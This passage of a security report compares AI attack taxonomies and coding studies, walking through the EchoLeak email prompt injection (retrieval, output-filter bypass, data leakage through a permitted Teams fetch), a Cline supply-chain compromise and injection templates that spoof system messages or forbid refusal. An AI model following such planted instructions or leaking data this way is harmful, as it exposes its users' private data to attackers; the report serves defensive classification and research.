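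OWASP ranks the risks using a vote of practitioners and, for the first time, a record of incidents. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database.

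That may be true, but a low count alone doesn't show whether a risk is well defended against or just uncommon. Compound incidents are also hard to classify. EchoLeak could count as injection, based on the method, or as disclosure, based on the result. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, with few votes and many incidents, and rose from ninth place to seventh. Excessive agency had support from both votes and incidents and rose from sixth to third.

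A risk list can link an attack to an entry only loosely. In an earlier edition of OWASP's list, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* includes the copying of Proofpoint's email filter among its references. This is defensible because the filter revealed its scores in email headers, but ATLAS treats the same exercise mainly as model copying and evasion.

The new edition makes it easier to use several schemes together. According to Invicti, an appendix maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software flaw), and lists the version it used of each. The version matters for a catalogue like ATLAS, which changes every month. An analyst can now go from LLM10 to a matching software weakness, which may describe E5 better than an AI taxonomy does. But the appendix only connects names for similar risks, so an analyst would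 still have to work out that E3 made E4 possible.

OWASP advises planning for a successful injection. OWASP (2026) quotes Steve Wilson, the LLM list's founder, who wants enforceable limits on "what these systems can access, decide and do." This is good advice against chains because it focuses on the later steps, even though the list ranks injection, the first step, highest.

### Cisco's attempt to join the pieces

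Cisco, which sells network and AI security products, published a much larger scheme in December 2025. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that each existing framework covers only part of the problem. Attackers often use a technical method to obtain harmful content, yet most frameworks treat the method and the content separately.

The scheme has 19 objectives, meant to represent the attacker's aims, followed by 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Below these are procedures, the exact steps and tools of one attack. Chang and colleagues do not count them because procedures change too fast. Of the subtechniques, 25 are types of harmful content, from malware and hate speech to unauthorised medical advice. A tester can therefore pair a method with a result, for instance by checking whether each kind of jailbreak can produce each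 type of content. In the Storm-2139 case, an analyst could record both the jailbreak and the sexual images, whereas NIST's index has only a broad category for misuse.

The connection between aims and techniques is less convincing. Chang and colleagues define objectives as the attacker's ultimate goals, but their list includes jailbreaking, persistence and supply-chain compromise, which attackers normally use to achieve something else. They also list one objective for each technique, although they acknowledge that techniques often serve several objectives or act as intermediate steps.

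| Step | Closest technique or subtechnique | Listed objective |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Obfuscation of an indirect prompt injection (1.2.2) | Goal Hijacking |
| E2 | Knowledge Base Poisoning (6.1.1) | Feedback Loop Manipulation |
| E3 | LLM Data Leakage (8.2.2) and Abuse of Delegated Authority (14.2) | Data Privacy Violations and Privilege Compromise |
| E4 | Insecure Output Handling (12.2) | Action-Space and Integration Abuse |
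| E5 | Data Exfiltration / Exposure (8.2) | Data Privacy Violations |

The attacker in EchoLeak wanted to steal data, but the attack's steps fall under five objectives. "Abuse of Delegated Authority" is a useful entry because it describes the confused deputy problem more directly than the other schemes do. E4 matches poorly at the lowest level because the only subtechnique under insecure output handling covers malicious code, and EchoLeak's output was a link.

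Some codes also change meaning within the report. AITech-1.3 means multi-agent prompt injection in the main text but goal manipulation in the appendix, and OB-002 changes from data theft to jailbreaking. Writing the name beside the code when recording an attack avoids this ambiguity.

Cisco's scheme covers the Cline attack better. It has separate taxonomies for MCP threats (14 types) and the AI supply chain (22 types). The supply chain taxonomy includes attacks on the automated jobs that build and publish software, which covers the altered cache that has no number in NIST's index. Cisco's scheme also has entries for credential theft and malicious packages.

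Chang and colleagues find gaps in how ATLAS covers content safety, attacks through several types of data, and agent coordination. They add that it relies on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones, and that it doesn't prescribe controls or governance. Their comparison table gives ATLAS a "No" for content safety, agents and tools, multimodal attacks, and integration, while Cisco's own framework gets a "Yes" in all seven rows.

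The point about documented attacks is correct and follows from how MITRE builds its catalogue. The "No" for agents and tools was already too harsh when Cisco published it, because ATLAS had included techniques against agents since September 2025. ATLAS also lists defences for its techniques, though it leaves governance to other frameworks. Its Storm-2139 record includes harm from generated images.

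A company comparing its own product with free alternatives has an interest in the result, and the choice of rows matters as much as the scores. None of the seven rows covers whether a framework can record the order of an attack's steps or which steps depended on others. ATLAS would have scored at least "Partial" on such a row. Cisco's taxonomy would have had difficulty earning a "Yes" because its codes list methods and results without connecting them.

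## How well do the taxonomies cover compound attacks, and do people apply them alike?

Cisco's framework got full marks in a table whose rows Cisco chose. Other researchers have measured coverage more systematically, by checking whether existing schemes have a place for each attack on a list. A separate question is whether two people who classify the same attack independently give it the same label. A scheme with a single category called "attack" would score perfectly on both coverage and agreement, so high scores don't prove that a scheme is useful, although low scores can show where it fails.

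### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to a NIST request for information, scores sixteen security frameworks on how well they address threats to multi-agent systems. The researchers first wrote an 86-chapter technical description of such systems, then used a generative AI model to search each part for threats. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which a professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed. The published list has 193 main threats in nine categories, such as injection, memory poisoning and the coupling of agents to tools.

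Some of the entries describe compound attacks. In one, an attacker splits an instruction across several documents, and the agents that retrieve the documents put it back together. In another, one agent builds a tool's parameters from untrusted data, and a second agent runs the tool without knowing where the data came from.

Each framework received a score from 1 to 3 on each of the 193 threats, and Nguyen and colleagues expected an average of at least 2. If a score of 2 or more counts as coverage, OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind its agentic top ten, covered the most threats, about 126 (65.3%). A generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office led on threats that arise during development and operation. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

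Non-determinism, meaning that an agent may act differently each time it gets the same task, had the lowest average score (1.231), followed by data leakage (1.340). Each score of 2 or 3 is at least one point above the minimum of 1, so at most 23.1% of the scores for non-determinism and 34% of those for data leakage were 2 or higher.

The result for data leakage is odd, since NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS and OWASP's LLM list all have entries for it. The way the researchers made their list probably explains this. Their prompts required the AI model to explain how each threat differed from the known risks of single AI systems, to avoid repeating NIST's taxonomy and related publications. The list therefore leaves out much of what the older frameworks were written to cover. A low score for data leakage suggests that a framework contains little about leakage between agents, but not that it covers leakage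 badly in general.

The list has other weaknesses. It repeats one threat under two of the main headings, so a framework that overlooks it could lose points twice. In that threat, an assistant's inline suggestions run tools that the user can't see. Several other entries concern particular NVIDIA products, which a general framework has no reason to mention.

Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, no framework achieved majority coverage of any category. If coverage means a score of at least 2, this can't be right, because a framework that covers 65.3% of the whole list must cover more than half of at least one category. The claim could be true of average scores, since a framework that scored 2 on 65.3% of the threats and 1 on the rest would average 1.65, below the expected 2. The introduction also names six frameworks, including NIST's taxonomy and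 ATLAS, and mentions thirteen others, which makes nineteen instead of sixteen. OWASP's lead is plausible, because its agentic project deals with this kind of system, but the exact percentages should carry little weight.

### Eleven attack types against NIST and ATLAS

Kiribuchi and colleagues took a much shorter list from published research and existing guides. They grouped known attacks into eleven types by technical method, then compared each type with the versions of NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS current in the first half of 2025. Most types had a match in both. The table shows the exceptions, including two subtypes of attack on training data.

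| Attack | NIST's 2025 taxonomy | ATLAS in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection: the attacker distributes a model that contains malicious code | No match | Unsafe artifacts; injected payload |
| Adversarial fine-tuning: the attacker trains a model further to remove its safeguards or extract training data | No match | No match |
| Rowhammer | Model extraction (.031) | No match |
| Prompt stealing: the attacker works out a prompt from the picture it produced | Data extraction (.038) | No match |
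| Attribute inference: the attacker works out an unknown fact about a person in the training data | Reconstruction (.032) | No match |
| Property inference | Property inference (.034) | No match |

Even when an attack matches a NIST entry, the match can be partial. In the research that Kiribuchi and colleagues cite, Rowhammer leaked a model in one study and made models malfunction in others, but NIST's number for model extraction fits only the leak. One attack type can also match many entries. Prompt injection corresponds to six NIST numbers and data poisoning to five. Kiribuchi and colleagues think this overlap makes the NIST scheme harder to use. Their example is indirect prompt injection (.015) and misaligned outputs (.027), which they see as the same attack described in terms of different objectives.

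Their own scheme avoids the repetition by separating the method from its impact, which works well for some combined attacks. For example, one row of their summary lists training-data leakage as an impact of data poisoning, and lists adding training data and sending many queries as the abilities the attacker needs. The label "poisoning" alone would not show that the attacker needs both.

Kiribuchi and colleagues' taxonomy works less well when part of the attack is conventional. They assume that ordinary security measures are already in place, and leave out attacks that exploit standard software weaknesses unless they interfere with the AI itself. Their taxonomy classifies EchoLeak as a prompt injection that leaks internal data, but has no category for the Teams service in E5. It would also leave out the first step of an attack that starts with an ordinary break-in.

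They do record some connections between attacks. Their diagram of impacts has dashed arrows from an impact to the attacks it can make easier, and they describe model extraction as a stepping stone to evasion, as in the attack on Proofpoint's filter. NIST's index has nothing like these arrows. But the arrows show only what could follow in general, not what an attacker did in a particular case.

The comparison with ATLAS also covers only the techniques listed as of June 2025. MITRE has since added dozens more, so anyone planning tests today would need to check whether each gap remains.

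### Scoring other schemes against one's own list

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) made the widest comparison in *PIAtlas*. They checked the categories of 44 taxonomies, standards and sets of labels, including NIST's, MITRE's and OWASP's, against their own new taxonomy. Their taxonomy sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, and leaves out how the text reaches the model and what the attacker wants.

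Of the 1,488 categories they found, 779 matched at least one of their six classes. The other 709 described something else, such as a goal or a route of entry. One class, structural spoofing, covers text that imitates a trusted part of the conversation, such as a fake system message. Only 8 of the 29 schemes in their main table had a category for it. ATLAS had one, but NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's LLM list did not.

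This finding is useful to people who write test prompts, but it would be unfair to grade NIST on it, because Vassilev and colleagues did not set out to classify how attackers word their texts. Every comparison in this group has the same problem. The researchers list the attacks or features they think matter, then find that schemes written for other purposes match the list imperfectly. Damianakis and Psounis give their own taxonomy the top rating for all six classes in their table, and Cisco's framework did similarly well in Cisco's own comparison.

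A reported gap can be real even if the people reporting it have an interest in the outcome. Kiribuchi and colleagues report that NIST's index has no number for malicious code in a model file, and anyone can check the index and see that this is correct. Individual gaps like this are easier to trust than coverage totals, which depend on how many entries the list of threats gives to each subject. Splitting one uncovered threat into five entries would lower a framework's percentage even though the framework hadn't changed.

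A fairer list of threats would still not measure coverage of compound attacks well, because the studies score one threat at a time. A framework with good entries on prompt injection, retrieval, unsafe output and data leakage would get full marks for every part of EchoLeak, even if none of its entries explained that the email had to be retrieved before the model could follow it, or that the link was harmless until a permitted service fetched it. Nguyen and colleagues' list includes several compound attacks as threats of their own, but even then a framework can cover the subject without giving an analyst any way to write down the steps.

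### Two coders and 284 attacks

Published mappings suggest that people apply the schemes differently. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify the ATLAS technique for poisoning a retrieval system (T0070) as prompt injection. Dehghantanha classifies it as an attack on the retrieval index, which he lists separately from prompt attacks. Both choices are reasonable, since planted documents often contain instructions, but someone counting prompt injections would get a different total from each mapping.

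*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of disagreement. The team looked for reports of malicious attacks on agents published up to July 2026, screened 186 sources and kept 98. Two coders read these independently, and a resolver settled their differences by going back to the sources. The dataset has 284 attacks, each assigned exactly one of eight primary classes.

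Each attack is classed by its decisive cause. In one disputed case, a backdoor planted in a model took effect when the agent used a tool. One coder classed this as a tool attack and the other as a backdoor. The resolver chose backdoor, because the tool was only where the harm appeared. The coders recorded the attack's target, point of entry, abused capability, objective and impact in separate fields, so these details were kept even though the attack had a single class.

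The coders chose the same class in 78.6% of the 159 records they could compare. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would match if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The reported kappa for the classes was 0.75. With an observed agreement of 0.786, this implies a chance agreement of about 0.15, since (0.786 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) is about 0.75. Because the eight classes were used fairly evenly, few matches would occur by chance, so the coders applied the classes in much the same way.

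Another field in the study shows why agreement needs to be corrected for chance. The coders recorded whether each source had an empirical part and agreed on 97 of the 98 sources (98.98%), yet kappa was about 0. This would happen if one coder answered "yes" for all 98 sources and the other for 97. The agreement expected by chance would then also be 97 out of 98, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be zero. The coders may have read every source carefully, but we can't tell from a field with almost no variation.

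### Where one attack ends

The 78.6% figure covers only attacks that both coders recorded under the same identifier. One coder recorded 280 attacks and the other 251. Together they used 367 different identifiers, of which they shared 164 (45%). Five of the shared records lacked a class from at least one coder. The coders therefore recorded the same attack and gave it the same class in 125 cases, about a third of the 367.

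The coders did not necessarily miss hundreds of attacks each, because one may have recorded a single attack where the other recorded two. The resolver had to sort out overlapping records as well as missing ones, and the published figures don't separate the two. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their agreement figures do not measure how well the coders agreed on finding or splitting attacks.

The rules for counting one attack or two leave room for judgement. Coders should record two attacks when the cause or the attack surface differs materially, or when a difference in access, delivery, point of entry or trigger makes it a different process. A different objective or victim model is not enough. Instructions in a web page and in an email can count as one attack, because both exploit the same confusion of instructions with data. Two attacks that arrive in the same file count separately if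 one depends on the model following text and the other depends on code running. Passing through several stages doesn't by itself justify splitting a compound incident.

Under these rules, coders could justify recording the Cline case as either one attack or two. One coder could record a single attack in which an issue title led through several stages to a published package. Another could record a prompt injection that made the agent install something, and a separate supply-chain attack that depended on an install script and altered cache files.

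EchoLeak would probably get a single record, but coders could disagree about its class. The class for memory and retrieval poisoning applies when the poisoned store is indispensable to the attack, not when it only delivers the instructions. The attack depended on Copilot retrieving the email, but the email was there to deliver instructions, so most coders would probably choose prompt injection. Neither class would show the mistake in the list of permitted addresses.

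For chains, deciding where one record ends and the next begins therefore matters more than choosing a class. Someone can correct a wrong class later, because the record still exists. But if a coder merges five steps into one record, four of them may leave no trace in the classes. Splitting the steps into separate records keeps them all but loses the link between them, because the dataset connects attacks with safeguards and not with other attacks.

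Where coders draw the boundaries between attacks also changes the statistics. Suppose ten incidents each consist of a prompt injection followed by four steps of other kinds. A coder who merges each incident under its first cause reports ten attacks, all of them prompt injections. A coder who splits them reports fifty, of which 20% are prompt injections. The two could agree on the class of every injection they both recorded and still disagree about whether most attacks are prompt injections.

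The final dataset shows how much the unit of counting can matter.

| Class | Sources | Attacks | Attacks per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 38 | 57 | 1.5 |
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 21 | 70 | 3.3 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 21 | 34 | 1.6 |
| Attacks between agents | 12 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Backdoors and triggers | 14 | 19 | 1.4 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 10 | 24 | 2.4 |
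| Skills and supply chain | 17 | 51 | 3.0 |
| Goal and planning manipulation | 4 | 11 | 2.8 |

Prompt injection has the most sources, but tool attacks make up the largest group of attacks. Papers on tools may describe more kinds of attack. The rules may also divide tool attacks more finely, since the same trick on different web pages counts once, while different parts of a tool's interface may count separately. Truong-Le and colleagues say these counts describe the literature, not how common the attacks are in practice.

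The class agreement may overstate how consistently coders classify compound attacks. Kappa was calculated only on records whose boundaries the coders had drawn alike, and these are likely to be the simpler cases.

### When an attack enters and when it takes effect

A chain can pause between steps, and Truong-Le and colleagues recorded part of this by giving each attack a point of insertion and a condition for activation. Of the 34 attacks that poison memory or retrieval, 31 take effect when the agent retrieves or recalls the planted material. All 19 backdoors wait for their trigger, and 53 of the 70 tool attacks take effect when the agent selects or calls a tool. They also published counts for selected combinations of the two, including these:

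| Where the attacker inserts it | What activates it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The agent selects or calls the tool | 33 |
| Outside content | The agent processes it immediately | 28 |
| Skill file | Code runs or the software builds | 22 |
| Tool output | The agent processes it immediately | 18 |
| Message between agents | It spreads from agent to agent | 16 |

In another selected combination, ten attacks entered through the agent's memory and took effect only when the agent recalled them. A scan at insertion could miss these attacks because nothing harmful has happened yet.

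The figures record conditions, not lengths of time, so a planted memory that an agent recalls after a minute goes in the same row as one it recalls after six months. Some of the percentages follow from the definitions. An attack counts as a backdoor only if a trigger activates it, so the figure of 19 out of 19 was certain in advance, as Truong-Le and colleagues partly acknowledge. They publish no agreement figures for the insertion and activation fields, so it is unclear whether two coders would fill them in alike.

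EchoLeak shows how coders might differ. The email waited in the mailbox until the employee asked a suitable question, which suggests activation on retrieval. Once the email was in the model's input, Copilot followed its instructions at once, which suggests immediate processing. Whether a coder sees a delay depends on whether they count the mailbox as part of the system or start at the model's input.

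### Several labels for one attack

Damianakis and Psounis apply their six classes to pieces of text, so one injection can have several classes and they don't have to choose a decisive cause. For example, a template from the AgentDojo benchmark puts a message inside a tag that presents it as a notice to the model (structural spoofing). The message is signed with the user's name (social engineering) and tells the model to do an extra task first (instruction manipulation). The other classes are obfuscation, scenario framing (such as giving the model a role to play) and output coercion (such as forbidding the model to refuse).

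The labelled dataset contains 8,663 texts from public collections. Of the 4,663 texts from ordinary benchmarks, only 38.3% had exactly one class, and the rest had two or more. The other 4,000 came from a competition in which people attacked an email assistant with working defences and could adapt to them. Adding up the published share of texts in each class gives an average of about 1.9 classes per text in the benchmarks and 3.3 in the competition. Allowing only one label per attack would therefore discard more information about the competition texts than about the benchmark texts.

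It would also leave very little variety. Nearly every text gives the model some instruction, so 99.2% of the benchmark texts have the label for instruction manipulation. Someone choosing a single label would need another rule to decide which other class was important enough to replace it.

Agreement is harder to measure when a text can have several labels. An AI model assigned the labels, and one of the researchers labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's answers. Their agreement, measured by micro-F1, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for the more detailed techniques. Wrong and missing labels both lower the score, which is 1 when there are neither. Unlike kappa, micro-F1 doesn't correct for chance, and a program that labelled every benchmark text only as instruction manipulation would score about 0.68. The model's 0.97 is much higher, but it measures how closely the model followed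 the scheme's own designer. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that a single human annotator can't show whether two people would agree.

Their labellers also had an easier task than the people who coded *Agents of Chaos*. Each text was already a separate record, so they didn't have to decide how many attacks a 20-page paper contained. The high score is compatible with the low overlap in the other study, because the score measures only agreement on labels, while the overlap also depends on how coders separate the attacks.

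The labels have no order, which matters little within a single text but a great deal in a chain. Damianakis and Psounis label EchoLeak as instruction manipulation plus social engineering, because the email addressed its human recipient, described its instructions as a routine procedure and gave compliance as the reason not to mention it. These labels describe the wording behind E1 and E3 well, but the scheme leaves out delivery, which here includes the retrieval, the link and the Teams service. Damianakis and Psounis found that none of the thirteen real disclosures they examined needed more than three classes, but they add that in many of them the important trick was in the delivery.

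Other researchers fill in several fields instead of attaching several labels of one kind. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, records the attacker's position, the connections involved, the attack path and the resulting risk for each of 44 evaluation studies. The separate fields distinguish cause from result and let a reader see which studies cover a given combination.

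### Enabling goals and final goals

Dehghantanha's scheme allows one attack to have several goals and partly indicates their order. He divides its seven goals into enablers, which give the attacker more power, and outcomes, which do the damage. Privilege escalation, persistence and supply-chain compromise are enablers. Data theft, wasted resources and fraud are outcomes. Making the agent break its rules can be either. An analyst can then describe an attack as one goal leading to another, such as privilege escalation leading to data theft.

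EchoLeak fits that pair, since the attacker first gained use of the employee's read access and then took the data. The mail assistant that forwards messages to an attacker fits it too, so the NIST numbers could not separate those two attacks either. Dehghantanha's five attack paths do separate them, which helps identify the right fix for each. EchoLeak is closest to the path in which someone poisons an index, a user asks a question and the response causes the harm. The mail assistant follows the path from outside content through the model to a tool.

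In another path, the "cross-tool pivot", the attacker uses one tool to prepare the conditions for another. The Cline attack fits this path, since a program started by the agent left files in a cache for the nightly job. Dehghantanha writes that the five paths capture most observed exploits, but he gives no count, and a long attack may need more than one path. Attacks that spread between agents are also hard to map to other schemes. He found no one-to-one match for this spread in ATLAS, although elsewhere in the paper he cites the ATLAS entry for self-replicating prompts.

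Whether a technique is an enabler or an outcome also depends on the attack. His grouping always treats supply-chain compromise as an enabler, and it would have been one at Cline if the attacker had used the altered package to steal passwords. But as far as anyone knows, publishing the package was the last thing the attacker did, which would make the compromise an outcome.

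## What would a classification need in order to describe a chain?

A technique's label can't show whether the technique was the attacker's aim or a way to reach something else, because that depends on the other steps in the chain. For the same reason, EchoLeak's labels leave out much of what a defender would want to know about it.

### What the labels lose about EchoLeak

NIST's index gives EchoLeak two or three numbers but doesn't put them in order, although Copilot had to retrieve the email before the model could follow its instructions. ATLAS does record an order, but it lists the attacker setting up a server before sending the email, even though sending the email didn't require the server. A record therefore also has to state what each step makes possible for the next. For example, E3 gave the attacker influence over Copilot's answer, and E4 depended on that influence.

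ATLAS lists only one target for the whole attack, although the attack crossed several trust boundaries. To find other attacks that left by the same route, an analyst would have to search by the *boundary crossed* at each step.

The attacker also used *authority* that belonged to others. E3 relied on the employee's right to read internal documents, and E5 relied on the Teams service being on the list of permitted addresses. Removing either authority would not have affected the other.

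The email could wait in the mailbox for an hour or a month. To describe this *delay*, a record must include the event that ended it, in this case a question on a matching subject. The delay matters to defenders because if they improved a filter that checks mail only on arrival, it would still miss hostile emails already in the mailbox.

A classification needs a separate field for the owner of each component, because a step gets the same label whoever runs the component. Microsoft ran the filter, the retriever, the page and the Teams service, so one company could repair every step. Cline's maintainers, however, depended on GitHub's cache and npm's tokens as well as their own agent.

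The researchers found a SharePoint service that would also have fetched the attacker's address, if the employee had first accepted an invitation. A record of only the finished attack leaves out such *alternative routes*, so a defender who closes the Teams route may think the problem is solved.

The last missing field is for *steps that involve no AI*. The fetch in E5 was ordinary web traffic, which NIST leaves to other taxonomies. A record limited to attacks on the model would end before the data left the company.

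### Chains and composites of software weaknesses

Older security work has tools for recording several of these fields. CWE, a catalogue of software flaw types, records how one weakness can depend on another. Earlier classifications had not done this formally, according to a CWE document quoted in a guide by Risk Based Prioritization.

MITRE's *Chains and Composites* defines a chain as a sequence of weaknesses in which one directly creates the conditions for the next. In its main example, a program calculates how much memory to reserve, but the result is too large for the computer to store and wraps around to a small number. The program reserves too little memory and later writes past the end of it. The calculation error is the primary weakness, and the write past the end is the resultant one.

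Almost 90 weaknesses in the list can lead to at least one other. MITRE has given three very common chains their own numbers, but it doesn't always use them consistently. The memory example is CWE-680 in the list but CWE-690 in the introduction to the same page, and it is CWE-691 in one entry of MITRE's *CWE Glossary* and CWE-680 in another.

A composite is a combination of weaknesses that must all be present at the same time. Suppose a program regularly writes to a file with a predictable name in a folder that other users can change. An attacker can put a link with that name in the folder just before the program opens the file, so that the program overwrites a different file. The attack needs the predictable name, the loose permissions and the right timing, so a developer can prevent it by removing any one of them. MITRE's *CWE VIEW* counts only four composites among 944 weaknesses.

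EchoLeak's steps formed a chain, but its weaknesses were closer to a composite, a set of weaknesses that must all be present at once. The list of permitted addresses was already too broad before the email arrived, and nothing the model did made it worse. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is similar, since the danger requires private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Describing an attack as a composite shows defenders that removing any part will help, but it doesn't record the order in which the attacker used the parts.

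MITRE has hardly applied these relations to AI. Prompt injection (MITRE, CWE-1427) and the failure to check a generative model's output (MITRE, CWE-1426) each have an entry, but as of 27 October 2026, neither was in the list of chains. The only weakness in the list specific to generative AI was the insecure setting of a model's inference parameters, which control how it generates output.

CWE covers E5 better. Two of its weaknesses, an overly permissive cross-domain policy and an unintended proxy, resemble what went wrong there. Both can expose a resource to the "wrong sphere". MITRE defines a control sphere as the resources and behaviours available to actors who share the same security restrictions, so the edge of a sphere is similar to a trust boundary. CWE can therefore describe the end of EchoLeak, but it has no link from the injection to the unchecked output.

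The same gap appears in MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques that links weaknesses to attacks and countermeasures. Its page for prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, shows no neighbouring entries, related attacks or defences.

For example, a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, let template files in a code repository replace the AI assistant's system instructions when a user opened the repository. An attacker who published such a repository could then either leak data through a Markdown image or run commands. The GCVE vulnerability database describes both outcomes in prose, but the flaw's labels are two CWE numbers with no stated relation between them.

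### Attack patterns that can precede one another

CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) is a related catalogue that describes attackers' methods rather than the weaknesses they exploit. MITRE's *CAPEC List Version 3.9* contains 559 attack patterns. Each can have "CanPrecede" and "CanFollow" links to others, according to MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2023). An entry can also list prerequisites, the conditions that must exist for the attack to succeed. Software can follow the links, but the prerequisites are descriptions written for people.

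An entry can name several weaknesses, but MITRE explains that any one of them may be enough for the attack to succeed. The entry therefore cannot show, as a CWE composite can, that an attack needs all of them.

MITRE's attack catalogue once had a separate entry for an attack in which someone writes malicious script into a log, and the script runs when an administrator views the log in a browser. MITRE withdrew the entry because the catalogue already had patterns for log forging and cross-site scripting, and a link between them that covered the combined attack (MITRE's *CAPEC-106* (2014)).

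MITRE dated the schema January 2023, a month before the earliest of the 36 attacks in the promptware study, so it predates nearly all the attacks on assistants and agents in this report. A "can precede" link could still connect indirect prompt injection to data theft if someone added those patterns.

### Attack graphs and Attack Flow

An attack graph can show exactly how steps depend on each other. In the version most useful here, each action has preconditions (facts that must already be true) and effects (facts it makes true). Software starts with the attacker's initial capabilities, adds the effects of every action whose preconditions hold, and repeats until nothing new appears. To test a fix, the defender removes a fact or an action and reruns the process.

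MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes Attack Flow, a format for recording attacks in nearly this way. In the Center's *Introduction*, an arrow from one action to another means that the second can't happen until the first has succeeded, which is a stronger claim than that the first came earlier. A condition between two actions describes what the first achieved. An AND operator requires every incoming path to succeed, and an OR operator requires only one.

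The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Language* also defines fields for start and end times, for the assets an action changes or relies on, and for confidence. The confidence scale has seven levels, from "speculation" (0) to "certainty" (100). The scale would suit the Cline case, where it is certain that the altered package was published but only probable that the credential was stolen through the cache. It would also let MITRE mark the steps in its Clearview record that "could have" happened.

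| Missing field | CWE chains and composites | CAPEC | Attack Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Primary and resultant weaknesses | "Can precede" links | Arrows |
| What a step makes possible | Only that one weakness can lead to another | Prerequisites, in prose | Conditions and effects |
| Boundary crossed | In the names of some weaknesses | No field | No field |
| Authority used | No field | Possibly among the prerequisites | No field |
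| Delay | No field | No field | Start and end times |
| Owner of the component | No field | No field | No field |
| Alternative routes | Several weaknesses can lead to the same one | Several links | OR operator |
| Steps that involve no AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Analysts can work around some of Attack Flow's gaps with user-defined tags, a feature of the fourth version that Cunningham and Robbins announced in July (*Attack Flow*, 2026). A tag could name a component's owner or the boundary an action crosses, but software can't compare flows unless analysts agree on the tags.

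The new version also supports ATLAS, so an analyst can put ATLAS and ATT&CK techniques in the same flow. Analysts could already do this by hand, because the format accepts techniques from any catalogue, or none. MITRE drew flows of attacks on OpenClaw in February, so its analysts have used the general method on AI systems. The July announcement includes no example of an AI incident recorded in the new version.

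### EchoLeak as an attack graph

The table below shows the five steps with their preconditions and effects. It also includes the employee's question and the attacker's server, which are not in E1 to E5.

| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The attacker can email the employee, and the filter doesn't recognise the instructions. | Copilot can use the email. |
| E2 | Copilot can use the email, and the employee asks a question that matches it. | The email is in the model's input. |
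| E3 | The email and some private data are in the same input, and the model follows the email. | The attacker influences the answer and has the data included. |
| E4 | The attacker influences the answer, and the output filter misses the alternative form of link. | The page receives a web address containing the data. |
| E5 | The page loads the address as an image, a permitted service fetches it, and the attacker's server is running. | The attacker has the data. |

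The first four steps form a single line, but after E4 the researchers knew of three ways to get the data out. The employee could click the link, the Teams service could fetch the address, or the SharePoint service could fetch it if the employee had accepted the invitation. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the attacker gets the data if

*A* ∧ *S* ∧ (*K* ∨ *T* ∨ (*P* ∧ *I*))

where *A* means that E1 to E4 have succeeded, *S* that the server is running, *K* that the employee clicks, *T* that Teams fetches the address, *P* that SharePoint can fetch it, and *I* that the employee has accepted the invitation. Setting one of these to false shows what its removal would do.

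| What the defender or chance removes | What happens to the attack |
|---|---|
| Any of E1 to E4 | It fails on all three routes. |
| A question that matches the email | It waits until someone asks one. |
| Private data in the model's input | It has nothing worth sending. |
| The Teams service's permission | The automatic leak stops, but the other two routes remain. |
| The SharePoint service's permission | The automatic leak through Teams still works. |
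| The attacker's server | No data arrives until the attacker sets up another. |
| The instruction not to mention the email | The data still leaves, but Copilot may list the email as a source. |

This qualifies the advice to correct the list of permitted addresses. Blocking the Teams service stops the no-click leak that made EchoLeak unusual, but an employee could still click a link. An output filter that caught both forms of link would block all three routes, but it would have to recognise every way of writing a link, while the address list would only have to exclude services that fetch outside addresses. The graph shows which repairs would have worked against this version of the attack, but not which would be hardest to get around.

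It also contains only the routes the researchers found. If another permitted service also fetches outside addresses, removing Teams might not stop the automatic leak.

The graph also treats the preconditions of E1, E2 and E3 as separate facts, although the same email had to satisfy all of them. Attack Flow can connect all three actions to the same asset, so a reader would see that changing the email for one action might stop it working for another. Attack Flow can't show whether any email satisfies all the preconditions, so someone has to write one and try it.

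### Should a taxonomy supply sentences?

A reasonable objection is that a taxonomy should name individual attacks and leave investigators to describe how they were combined. An investigator can use the attack names in NIST's index to write an account of an incident, so the index doesn't need to list every possible combination.

Listing chains would indeed be hopeless. AI Security Platform (2026) gives ATLAS 84 techniques as of February 2026. If the same technique can appear more than once, the number of possible sequences of five is

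84⁵ = 4,182,119,424

or about 4.2 billion. With the roughly 101 techniques reported for May, it would be 10.5 billion. Most of these sequences make no sense, but someone would have to decide which ones do, and the next monthly release would add more.

Links like CAPEC's describe a chain as pairs of techniques. With 84 techniques, there are 84 × 84, or 7,056, ordered pairs, including a technique followed by itself. A team could review these, but pairs leave out context. Prompt injection can precede the display of an image, which can precede data theft, but the sequence leaks nothing if the model's input contained no private data. Pairs also can't show that a step needs two earlier results at once, as E3 needs both the email and the private data.

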